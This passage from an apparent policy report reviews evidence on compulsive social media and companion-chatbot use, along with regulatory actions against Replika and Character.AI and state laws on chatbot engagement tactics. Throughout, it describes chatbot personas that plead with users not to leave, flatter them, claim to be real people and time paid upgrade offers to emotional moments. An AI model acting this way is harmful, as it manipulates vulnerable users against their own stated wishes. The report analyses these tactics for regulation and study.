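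The demand for limits may be somewhat inflated, because the surveys encouraged participants to set limits that matched the screen time they had called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that a limit feature without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. Some people may also have wanted to please the researchers, although that poorly explains why they would keep a limit for twelve weeks. A separate measure also suggests that some participants wanted help cutting down. When they compared the bonus with a fixed payment, 24% said they valued the bonus more highly because they wanted a reason to cut down.

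The method also misses people who don't recognise their problem. People in the control group repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about 6 minutes a day, even after the researchers reminded them of their recent use. Teenagers may want few limits because they have not yet decided how much social media is good for them. Strong demand for limits is therefore good evidence of compulsive use, but compulsive use can be common even when demand is weak.

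Research reviewed in *SwitchTube* (2026) generally found that stricter tools reduce screen time more, yet most limits built into phones let users continue with a tap. Allcott and colleagues are studying a compromise in which users can extend a limit only after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. If temptation fades quickly, even a short wait lets people decide more calmly. The results would be relevant to the European Commission's complaint that TikTok's screen-time prompts are too easy to dismiss.

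### Changing the feed

A person's wish to use Instagram less doesn't show which feature is responsible. To find out, researchers have to change one feature for some users and leave it alone for others.

Guess and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of feed ranking in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* During the 2020 American election, they moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms. The researchers were mainly interested in politics, though, and the drop alone doesn't show whether people were glad to leave earlier or just bored.

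Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, come closer to answering that. They asked Twitter users about posts the engagement-based algorithm had chosen for them and posts from a chronological feed. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts, and its selection contained more anger and hostility towards the other side. Optimising for engagement can therefore select posts that people, on reflection, do not want.

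The most direct evidence on autoplay comes from television. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) found that 76 American users watched less per day and in shorter sessions with autoplay off. But the participants were split on whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. The sample is small, and a viewer choosing between hour-long episodes may behave differently from one swiping through short videos.

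Allcott and colleagues suggest classing a feature as addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and as merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds raise average use, so an ordinary A/B test cannot distinguish them. Allcott and colleagues say this distinction needs more research, and none of the three feed experiments was designed around it.

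Trials that reduce social media use or remove an app give a better idea of the effect on wellbeing. The table shows the change in an overall wellbeing index, in standard deviations.

| What changed | For how long | Effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Participants earned a bonus for using social media less | 3 weeks | +0.09 |
| Participants could set their own limits | Up to 6 weeks | +0.04 (not significant) |
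| Participants deactivated Facebook | 4 weeks | +0.09 |
| Participants deactivated Facebook or Instagram | 5 additional weeks | +0.05 |

These effects are small but not trivial. According to Allcott and colleagues, an effect of 0.09 is roughly 25% to 40% as large as that of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy. In their own experiment, the gain came mainly from better concentration. Neither treatment significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

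### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by a team from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the chatbot and one of three kinds of conversation, making nine groups. The versions were text, a voice with a professional manner, and a more expressive voice meant to be emotionally engaging. Participants talked about anything they liked, about set personal topics such as what they were grateful for, or about set impersonal topics such as how history shaped modern technology.

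People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the professional voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Because the versions were randomly assigned, the design caused the difference, although part of it may be because speaking takes longer than reading.

The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (excessive and compulsive use). By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average and also socialised slightly less. Because every group used a chatbot, holidays or the season could explain both changes, rather than chatbot use.

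Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, and they reported more problematic use. They chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, so this result is not randomised. Fang and colleagues compared people who had been equally lonely at the start, which removes some of the difference between heavy and light users. But this can't account for events during the month, such as a breakup in the second week that made someone feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. To show that heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty.

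The same problem affects some comparisons between versions. Among people who talked for equally long, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text. But the version changed how long people talked, so matching people by time undoes part of the randomisation. Six minutes a day is about average with the engaging voice, but a person who types for that long may be an unusually keen user. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, notes that the researchers first recorded dependence and problematic use at the end of week one. The baseline for these measures therefore includes any effect from the first week.

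The trial also included little heavy use. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, compared with the hour and a half Ruth spent with Nightjar in a single evening.

### Companion users over a year

For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who already used Character.AI, a companion chatbot, and 237 of them also shared their chats. About 12% of respondents said they used chatbots mainly for companionship, and they reported lower wellbeing than others who used chatbots as intensively. The paper appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

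Zhang and colleagues add that this link was stronger among intensive users. Among people who used chatbots mainly for something other than companionship, wellbeing was 0.30 points higher for each standard deviation of intensity. Among companionship users, the difference was almost zero (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The gap between the two groups therefore widened with intensity because other intensive users reported higher wellbeing, while intensive companionship users did no worse than lighter companionship users.

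The pattern for confiding in a chatbot is more worrying. Among companionship users, wellbeing was 0.30 points lower for each standard deviation increase in self-disclosure, while among other users it was slightly higher. But neither pattern was significant when the researchers identified companionship users from people's own descriptions of their chatbots, so both need to be replicated.

A single survey can't show whether AI companions lower wellbeing or unhappy people seek them out, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) therefore goes further than the data support. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers are still trying to identify which features might explain the correlation.

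In a follow-up published in September 2026, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. Heavily engaged users tended to stay that way, and those who did had lower wellbeing. The statistics fit the explanation that this was mostly because they spent less time with people in person. But the second survey measured engagement, time with people and wellbeing all at once, so people may equally have turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends.

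The effects were also small. A user who was one standard deviation more engaged at the start had wellbeing 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower by this route, and early engagement had no significant direct link with later wellbeing.

Another year-long study, in Psychological Science, followed adults in four English-speaking countries. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this may have made them lonelier over time. Following people over time gives better evidence about the order of events than a single survey does, but here too people chose how much they used chatbots.

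Randomised trials of companion chatbots have had more favourable results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, students who received a wellness companion improved more than those who did not. In one comparison, however, texting a randomly assigned peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

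The trials mostly found short-term benefits, while the longer surveys found links with poorer wellbeing. Both could be right if AI companionship is what Zhang calls a "social snack", which satisfies people briefly but doesn't nourish them. It's a good hypothesis, but testing it would take a trial that lasts a year rather than six weeks.

### Whether it is an addiction

Economists can call social media addictive without showing that it makes anyone ill, but clinicians usually apply a stricter standard. The DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, meaning that people have trouble controlling the behaviour and continue despite harmful consequences. It does not recognise social media addiction.

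The DSM-5 lists gaming as a condition for further study. It gives nine criteria, including withdrawal, loss of control and lying about time spent, and a person must meet at least five within a year for a diagnosis. The World Health Organization's classification, the ICD-11, does recognise gaming disorder. Shen and colleagues list its three features as impaired control, giving gaming priority over other activities, and continuing despite negative consequences.

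No such official criteria exist for chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that researchers mostly adapt questionnaires about social media, smartphone or internet addiction, or write their own. Some of these may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. A translator who would panic if ChatGPT failed before a deadline could tick the same box as someone who can't bear a night without a companion, although only one of them has a problem like Ruth's.

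Signs of addiction are also common among ordinary users. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, 84% of participants often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction, such as using their phone for longer than intended, and 41% had at least one sign of severe addiction. Most participants felt their phone made their life better.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compares dependence scales with young adults' own accounts and finds that the two do not match well. People who considered themselves dependent on chatbots differed from others in how often they used them and how their use had changed over time, but not significantly in how long each session lasted. This is a problem for laws that treat long sessions as the warning sign, because a reminder after several hours would never reach someone who opens the app forty times a day for two minutes at a time.

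Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review in Addictive Behaviors Reports of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but conclude that the studies establish neither true psychological attachment nor a distinct addiction. They instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement. Their conclusion reflects weak evidence and doesn't mean that nobody is addicted. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rated 16 of 22 empirical studies as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate, but selected and graded them alone.

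Some clinicians do not want to wait for better studies. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) argues that doctors can usefully treat intensive chatbot use as a behavioural addiction, because it may destabilise vulnerable people and in rare cases contribute to psychotic symptoms. The article is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an October 2026 editorial, proposes a different diagnosis, "AI attachment dysregulation", for people who cannot adapt when one particular relationship changes. If Nightjar replaced Otis with an equally charming persona, a person addicted to chatting might barely notice, but someone with attachment dysregulation would be distraught. The editorial presents the diagnosis as a hypothesis to test.

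Some users already consider themselves addicted. *Accros à ChatGPT ou Claude, ils rejoignent des groupes de parole* (Golberg, 2026) describes people who cannot stop using chatbots and attend Zoom meetings modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous. The meetings don't measure how common the problem is, but like self-set limits, they are evidence that some people make an effort to use a product less.

### Proving harm and proving impaired choice

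A regulator who must show harm has a modest case against social media and a weak one against companion chatbots. The social media trials found that using less improves adults' wellbeing a little on average. Allcott and colleagues' experiment included nobody under 18, and an average can't show a jury what made a particular person ill, as someone like K.G.M. must. The companion chatbot surveys give regulators good reason to demand more research from companies, but they would not support a claim that a given app made its users lonelier.

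The FTC also accepts that small losses to many people can be a substantial injury. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost the average social media user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across the United States. If the complaint is about autoplay, the fair comparison is between the platform with autoplay and the same platform without it, but nobody has estimated that difference in dollars. A company would instead point to the value of the whole platform, and the same researchers cite figures of between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans for a single large one.

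A regulator who only has to show impaired choice has a much stronger case. Most participants voluntarily set limits, kept them for weeks and used social media less as a result. That is strong evidence that many adults use these apps more than they want to, and it would help California argue that compulsive use is foreseeable. It doesn't show that any one feature causes the overuse, and people can overuse things that weren't designed to be irresistible, as they do with some foods.

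A company could close that gap cheaply by offering a random half of its users a switch each morning that turns off autoplay until the next day. If many of them used the switch and then watched less, autoplay would be overriding choices they had made in advance. If hardly anyone used it, autoplay would look more like a convenience, at least for people who know their own weaknesses.

Nightjar could run the same test on Otis's pleas by asking Ruth at noon each day whether he should accept her first goodbye that night, then following her answer only on randomly chosen days. She might say yes every day, and be in bed by 9:30 when the app follows her answer but still chatting at 10:10 when it doesn't. In that case, the pleas are overriding a choice she made that same day, whether or not a psychiatrist would call her addicted.

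## Replika and Character.AI before regulators and courts

The regulators and families who challenged Replika and Character.AI had no such experiment to rely on. They also had no law written for companion personas, so they used general laws on advertising, personal data and dangerous products. Those laws apply easily to a company's advertisements and age checks, but much less easily to what a persona says to keep someone chatting.

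### The complaint against Replika

In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. Anyone can make such a request, and the FTC does not have to act on it. Encode (2025), one of the three groups, says the complaint alleges both deceptive and unfair practices. The main allegations come from Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint Over AI Chatbot* (2025) and Chow's *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (2025). The table matches each allegation with the charge that seems to fit it best.

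| Allegation | Best charge | What the FTC would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements promised emotional and therapeutic benefits, language teaching and financial coaching | Deception | Luka had no reasonable basis for the promises |
| Advertisements misstated research and quoted users who did not exist | Deception | The claims were likely to mislead customers and affect their choices |
| Personas have invented life stories and keep a "diary" of feelings | Deception, with difficulty | Reasonable users would take the feelings for real |
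| Tapping a blurred "romantic" picture from the persona brings up an offer of the paid version | Unfairness | Users suffered a substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid |
| Personas suggest upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged moments | Unfairness | The same, with no benefit that outweighs the injury |

The fake testimonials would be the easiest to prove, but Luka could delete every misleading advertisement without changing anything about the app.

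The complaint also alleges that the human-like design is deceptive because it tricks users into unhealthy attachments. But *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) points out that users typically know a chatbot is not a person and become attached anyway. Users who know this have not been misled about it. Luka is in a weak position to make this argument, though, because it boasted in its advertisements that users forget they are talking to an AI.

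Among the design features, the upgrade offers are the best target because the FTC could count the money people spent. Luka could test whether the timing matters by showing the same offer at randomly chosen moments. If people bought more often during emotionally charged conversations and then cancelled more often within a week, the timing would be leading them to buy something they later decided they did not want.

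Chow also cites a 2023 study in which Replika's personas tried to speed up relationships by "giving presents" and starting conversations about confessing love. Some users became attached within two weeks. Ruth's gifts therefore have a real counterpart, but measuring the effect of the presents would require a comparison with users who got none.

Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier answered criticism of harmful messages by saying that nobody can "account for every single possible thing that people say in chat". That is a fair defence of a model's stray remark, but not of the blurred picture, because somebody had to build the offer behind it.

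The complaint also reached the FTC just as Ferguson, who had criticised the loot-box charges as a commissioner, became chair. In 2024 he had warned regulators against creating "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". A case based on emotional dependence would have had to overcome that objection.

### Italy's fine

Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, had acted against Replika much earlier. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked access to the app there. The authority suspended the order that June on condition that Luka made changes, including an age check at registration. Its final decision, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), found three main failings as of February 2023:

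- Luka had not identified a legal basis for each of its uses of personal data.
- Its privacy policy left out or obscured essential information.
- It had no age check, although it said the service was only for adults.

The third failing shows how data protection law can cover age checks. Under the principle of data minimisation, a company may process only the data it needs for its purpose. Luka's service was meant only for adults, so the company processed more data than it needed whenever a child signed up.

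Luka said it did not offer Replika to minors and that its contract with users gave it a legal basis for processing their data. It submitted no defence to the charge about age checks. After the 2023 order, Luka added an age gate and a 24-hour wait for anyone who failed it, but the authority found in 2025 that users could change their date of birth after signing up and that a child could avoid the wait by opening a private browser window and entering a different email address.

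The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *AI* (2025) reports that the fine was €5 million and that an appeal is pending. None of the breaches concerned manipulation. But in 2023 Luka had told the authority that it fine-tuned its model on short pieces of conversation, along with users' reactions, such as "love" or "funny", and their ratings of whether a conversation had left them happy, neutral or sad. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings suggests that this kind of training can teach a model to flatter people.

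The authority has opened a second inquiry, into how Luka trained the model, and may look at those ratings more closely. But it will be examining whether Luka had a legal basis for using them as personal data. If it did, Luka could keep training Replika to please users, regardless of how that affected their ability to stop using it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long romantic conversations with a Character.AI persona based on a Game of Thrones character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) lists the defendants as Character Technologies, which runs the app; its two founders; Google; and Google's parent, Alphabet.

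Garcia argued that the app's design was defective and not reasonably safe. The *Litigation Case Study* from the Center for Humane Technology, which supports her, calls the human-like personas the most prominent design feature and notes that the company advertised "AI that feels alive". In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also blamed the app's memory, which she said "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

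The company said its goal was a space that is "engaging and safe", according to the Free Speech Center, and its lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. In ruling on a request to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so Conway did not decide whether the app had manipulated Sewell or caused his death.

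#### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Character Technologies argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. The company could have raised the argument again later in the case.

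The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, considers this plainly wrong, because speech is stringing words together. He thinks it would have made more sense for the court to ask who was speaking. Goldman has the better argument, because if a chatbot's words were not speech at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. Treating them as speech would not have ended Garcia's case, since the First Amendment does not protect some kinds of speech, such as fraud and false advertising.

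The ruling on SB 976, California's law on social media feeds, would be little help here. Judge Davila found that ranking posts by predicted engagement conveyed hardly any message from the platform itself, but it is harder to argue that a chatbot persona's sentences convey nothing.

#### Defects in the app and words within it

Conway treated Character.AI as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of possible defects were that the app didn't check users' ages or give them a way to report problems. Goldman calls the distinction nonsensical, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

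He overstates this, since a court can assess an age check without reading any conversations. But the distinction is very hard to draw when the complaint is about manipulation. Autoplay is separate from the video it starts, while Otis's plea to Ruth is both the feature and the content. A court could perhaps treat a hidden instruction to discourage goodbyes as design and the resulting plea as expression. If the model instead learned to plead during training, the plaintiff would have to find the defect in how the company trained it.

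Conway also let these claims proceed:

- **Negligence.** By releasing the app, the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.
- **Deceptive practices.** Some personas insisted they were real people, and others carried labels such as "Psychologist" or "Therapist". Goldman thinks this was closer to gameplay than to marketing.
- **Unjust enrichment.** The company had allegedly used Sewell's data to hold his attention and so collect more data. Goldman objects that almost every business uses customers' data to encourage them to return.

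Garcia's evidence about what Google knew was more specific. Google decided in 2021 not to launch the model, after employees warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to its text. Conway found it plausible that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Goldman replies that either company might have fixed the problem in the meantime. That possibility is a good reason to hear the evidence before deciding.

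#### The settlement

In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech group FIRE sided with the company and asked Judge Conway to allow an immediate appeal. FIRE argued that early decisions about a new technology influence later ones and that delay discourages speech.

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the design was defective, and no appeals court ruled on the speech question. Other plaintiffs can cite Conway's order, but it does not bind other judges.

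### The FTC's questions to chatbot makers

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta, to answer questions about companion chatbots. Luka was not one of them, although the complaint against Replika was more than seven months old. The FTC can demand such answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* (2025) stresses the safety and privacy of children but adds that AI needs "room to innovate".

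The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) is much more searching than that suggests. Among other things, each company had to provide:

- the ways it makes money from its companions, and any connection it has drawn between income and engagement;
- features that were designed to make chats longer or more frequent, or that did so or were likely to;
- minutes of use per day at the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles, for each age group;
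- the hidden instructions for the 25 most popular characters in each age group;
- research, including A/B tests, on what affects the length of chats or harms users.

The second request covers a feature's effects as well as its purpose, so a company would have to include Otis's pleas even if nobody had planned them. The percentiles would reveal heavy users whom an average hides. The hidden instructions would help show whether a company had told its personas to retain users. Another question covers how much of each character is defined by the company and how much by its users.

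The FTC's orders also cover any adverse effects of "extended or excessive use", but the agency did not tell companies to ask users whether they had wanted to stop. It will therefore see evidence of compulsive use only if a company has already looked for it.

The companies had 45 days to reply. The FTC can publish confidential business information only in aggregated or anonymous form, so outsiders may never learn which company found what. The orders set no date for a report. The study cannot force companies to change their products, but it could provide the kind of evidence that Ferguson found lacking in the loot-box case.

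### The state attorneys general

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, including the makers of Replika and Character.AI, and described sycophantic outputs as dark patterns. That description would let states address flattery under existing consumer protection law.

A chatbot's interface consists mostly of words, so a company could only make a weak objection that flattery is content and not a feature of the interface, as a dark pattern such as a misleading button is. A state would find it harder to show that the flattery impaired a choice than to answer this objection. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are decent evidence that flattery impairs people's judgement about a quarrel, but weaker evidence that it brings them back to the chatbot.

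The letter has no legal force of its own, but a company that received it can hardly claim later that it was unaware of the problem. That would matter under any test based on knowledge.

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI under consumer protection law in January 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie summarises the allegation as a failure to protect minors. The company's settlement with the families does not resolve the state's claims.

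Character.AI had already made its biggest change in November 2025, when it stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its characters. This addresses much of the criticism about children if the age checks work, but it doesn't protect adults from chatbot messages begging them to stay.

### The case for a general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues call age gates and content filters "locks and blocks". They support both but consider them insufficient, because dependence on a companion can build over months of conversation even if no single message breaks a rule. Laws that address one harm at a time also leave the company's power over its users largely intact.

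Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in their users' best interests. They argue that people who benefit from a less powerful person's reliance on them usually owe that person something in return, a principle they find in negligence, employment and consumer law. Specific rules on known dangers would remain, but following them would not be enough to prove that a company had met its duty.

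A general duty would suit generated replies well, because a legislature cannot list every sentence that might keep a lonely person from going to bed. The duty could also apply when a company removes a feature. Fraser and colleagues report that users suffered emotionally when Replika tried to reduce overdependence, so the duty might require companies to make such changes gradually.

Fraser and colleagues expect companies to object that they could not tell in advance what the law required. They note that similar pressure led the United Kingdom to turn a planned broad duty for online platforms into fairly specific rules. In response, they argue that regulators and companies could write guidance together, and that courts already know how to apply standards such as reasonableness. They leave the details to later work.

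The objection is stronger here than for a ladder, because people disagree about what is good for a lonely adult. If Ruth says that her evenings with Otis are the best part of her day, a regulator should hesitate to tell Nightjar that those evenings are against her interests. The part of the duty about foreseeable harm has a different problem, since the evidence that companion apps harm users is still weak.

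Existing negligence law may also achieve part of what the proposal seeks. Conway accepted, at least for the purposes of Garcia's case, that releasing Character.AI could create a duty to control a foreseeable risk. But someone normally has to suffer an injury before suing for negligence, whereas a regulator could enforce a statutory duty earlier. The proposal would be easier to apply if it treated a user's stated wishes as the best evidence of her interests. Nightjar would then have to let Ruth leave when she said goodnight, without anyone having to decide whether Otis was good for her.

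## Four American tests for companion chatbots

California lawmakers considered a general duty of this kind for companion chatbots in 2026 but dropped it. Instead, California, Oregon and Washington have written lists of things a companion chatbot may not do to a child. This section compares four wordings: a clause California deleted from SB 243 in 2025, Oregon's SB 1546, Washington's HB 2225, and California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law).

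Suppose Nadia, who is 15, also uses Nightjar. She gets a badge for using it seven evenings in a row, as the app promised when she signed up. After 23 messages, Otis sends her an AI-generated "selfie", and the next one will come after a different number of messages. When she shows him a page of homework about volcanoes, he tells her she is the most gifted writer he has ever met. When she says goodnight, he replies, "Please don't go. I get so lonely without you." The table shows which of these features each wording would probably cover.

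| Feature | SB 243's deleted clause | Oregon's SB 1546 | Washington's HB 2225 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day badge | Perhaps, as encouragement to use the app more | Yes, if its purpose is to reinforce behaviour or hold her attention | Probably not | Probably not |
| Surprise selfie | Yes | Yes, with the same purpose | Probably not | Probably not |
| Warm praise | Unclear | Only as part of a system with that purpose | Yes, if it is excessive and designed to prolong use or create attachment | Yes, if it is excessive for the context |
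| Plea not to leave | Yes, as encouragement to use the app more | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The clause that California deleted

Drafts of SB 243 required the operator of a companion chatbot, meaning the company that makes it available, to take reasonable steps to stop it from rewarding users at unpredictable times or after a varying number of actions. The same duty applied to "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), which follows the bill's official summaries across versions, shows that the clause first protected only minors and then all users. Of the four wordings, only this one was written to protect adults such as Ruth.

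The ban on unpredictable rewards fits Nadia's selfies well because, like Ruth's gifts, they follow a timing rule that somebody at Nightjar wrote. This part of the clause doesn't cover the badge, because she knows in advance which day it will arrive.

The ban on encouraging engagement would have covered far more. Otis's plea encourages Nadia to use the app, and the badge arguably does too. Read literally, the clause would also have forbidden a chatbot to ask a friendly question such as "How did your exam go?", because the question invites a response.

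It was also unclear what counted as a reward. *SB 243* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, took the clause to cover "emotional cues" such as an unsolicited "I miss you". *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* (2025) gives other examples, including special messages, storylines and rare responses that users can unlock. If an ordinary reply that happens to please the user is also a reward, every chatbot gives rewards at unpredictable intervals, and an operator could comply only by shutting its chatbot down.

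The clause stayed in the bill until the end of the summer. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for the full Assembly, lists it in the version of 3 July 2025, but the next analysis, of the version amended on 4 September, does not. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September.

It is less certain why lawmakers removed the clause, but they most likely did so as part of a bargain with industry groups. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, reports that several of these groups came to support SB 243 after winning significant concessions, because they preferred it to a stricter rival, AB 1064. Two people briefed on the matter told Lima-Strong that the governor's office had been consulted on recent amendments. Senator Josh Becker, one of the bill's authors, said the final version dealt with the harms "without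 enforcing something that's either impossible for companies to comply with" or otherwise unworkable, but he was describing the whole bill.

In the letter that the Assembly committee quoted in July, the trade groups objected to the bill's definitions, notices, audits and private lawsuits, but said little about the clause on rewards. EFF, the digital rights group, attacked that clause directly, arguing that it restricted speech. If so, the state would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule, and EFF doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting adults.

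EFF was right about the ban on encouraging engagement, but its argument is weaker against the ban on unpredictable rewards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025) explains that a law restricts speech by content if officials must examine a message to decide whether it breaks the law. Officials could check the timing of Nadia's selfies without looking at them, but they would have to read Otis's praise to decide whether it was excessive. California may therefore have deleted the part that was easiest to defend in court, although its later law avoids EFF's objection about adults by focusing on children.

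The remaining provisions of SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and mainly require notices and protocols. For example, operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

### Oregon's purpose test

Oregon revived the idea of regulating rewards in March 2026. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires an operator to take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from giving a minor "a system of rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time the minor spends with it.

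The rewards can come "either on a variable schedule or otherwise". *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) summarises this as a rule about "variable rewards or affirmations", which omits "or otherwise". Those two words mean that a badge that arrives on a fixed day counts as much as a selfie that arrives at random. Whether the rule applies depends on the purpose of the rewards, not their predictability.

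Nadia would therefore have to prove why Nightjar gave her the badge and the selfies. Records of an A/B test would help her a lot. If the company tried several timing rules and kept the one that produced the most minutes of use, it could hardly deny that it wanted to increase use. It would be harder to prove the purpose of a company that copied the feature from a rival without testing it.

The purpose of "reinforcing behavior" is also very broad. A companion that gives a child a gold star for finishing her homework is reinforcing behaviour, and the Oregon text does not require that behaviour to be use of the app. The exemption for software used solely for education does not cover a companion that also helps with homework.

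Praise is harder to fit into the clause. "Affirmations" clearly includes compliments, but a single compliment doesn't amount to a system. If Nightjar's hidden instructions told Otis to praise users whenever their replies got shorter, Nadia would have a good case. If the flattery came from training on users' ratings, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o, she would struggle to show that anyone had chosen it for that purpose.

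Nightjar might also argue that the badge comes from the app, not from Otis. The act defines the companion and the platform separately. Its ban on sexual images mentions both, but its clause on rewards mentions only the companion. A court could reject that distinction because the definition of a companion covers a whole "system", but a careful drafter would have named both in the rewards clause.

The clause on farewells is easier to apply. When a minor indicates she wants to end a conversation, use the companion less, or delete her account, the companion may not respond with unsolicited messages of "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment". Otis wrote that he gets lonely, so Nadia does not have to prove why he sent the message.

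The same clause bans other attempts "to arouse guilt or sympathy", but not attempts to arouse curiosity. If Otis had said that he wanted to tell Nadia one more thing, he would probably have complied with the clause. That kind of reply kept people chatting longest in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. Nadia could still argue under the clause on rewards that the promised secret was part of a system for keeping her there, but that argument would be weak if it rested on a single message.

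### Washington's eight techniques

Washington's law concentrates on what chatbots say. The legislature found that companion chatbots, unlike social media and video games, are "uniquely capable of imitating empathy, affection, or intimacy". The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", including:

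- prompting a minor to return for emotional support or companionship;
- praising her excessively, in a way designed to create emotional attachment or prolong use;
- imitating a romantic partner;
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when she wants to leave, cut down or delete her account;
- producing output designed to isolate her from family and friends or make her depend on the chatbot alone;
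- encouraging her to keep things from her parents or other trusted adults;
- making statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest that she needs to return frequently;
- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them.

The items on praise, isolation and breaks require proof of design. The others do not, so Nadia could rely on Otis's plea without showing that anyone designed it. For the praise, she would have to show that it was excessive and designed to attach her to Otis or keep her there. An instruction to "make the user feel special so that she stays" would be enough to prove the design, but flattery that nobody had asked the model for might not be.

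A chatbot's curious "one more thing" fits this test more easily than Oregon's, because it could count as a statement that discourages a break. Nadia would still need evidence of how it was designed.

The badge and the selfies are probably lawful. A selfie might count as romantic if Otis posed as her boyfriend, and a badge might count as a listed technique if it told her to come back tomorrow. Because the list follows the word "including", a court could also apply the law to techniques not on it. But the law describes these techniques as ones that cause the chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user", and a badge for opening the app seven times doesn't obviously do that. Replika's relationship levels, which unlock greater "intimacy", would fit that description much better.

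It is also unclear whether Nadia must prove that each technique had this effect, or whether the legislature assumed that all eight have it. AB 1709, California's law on addictive feeds, is similarly ambiguous. If Nadia must prove the effect, the experiments on farewells would help her only a little, because they measured an extra minute or so of chat rather than a longer relationship.

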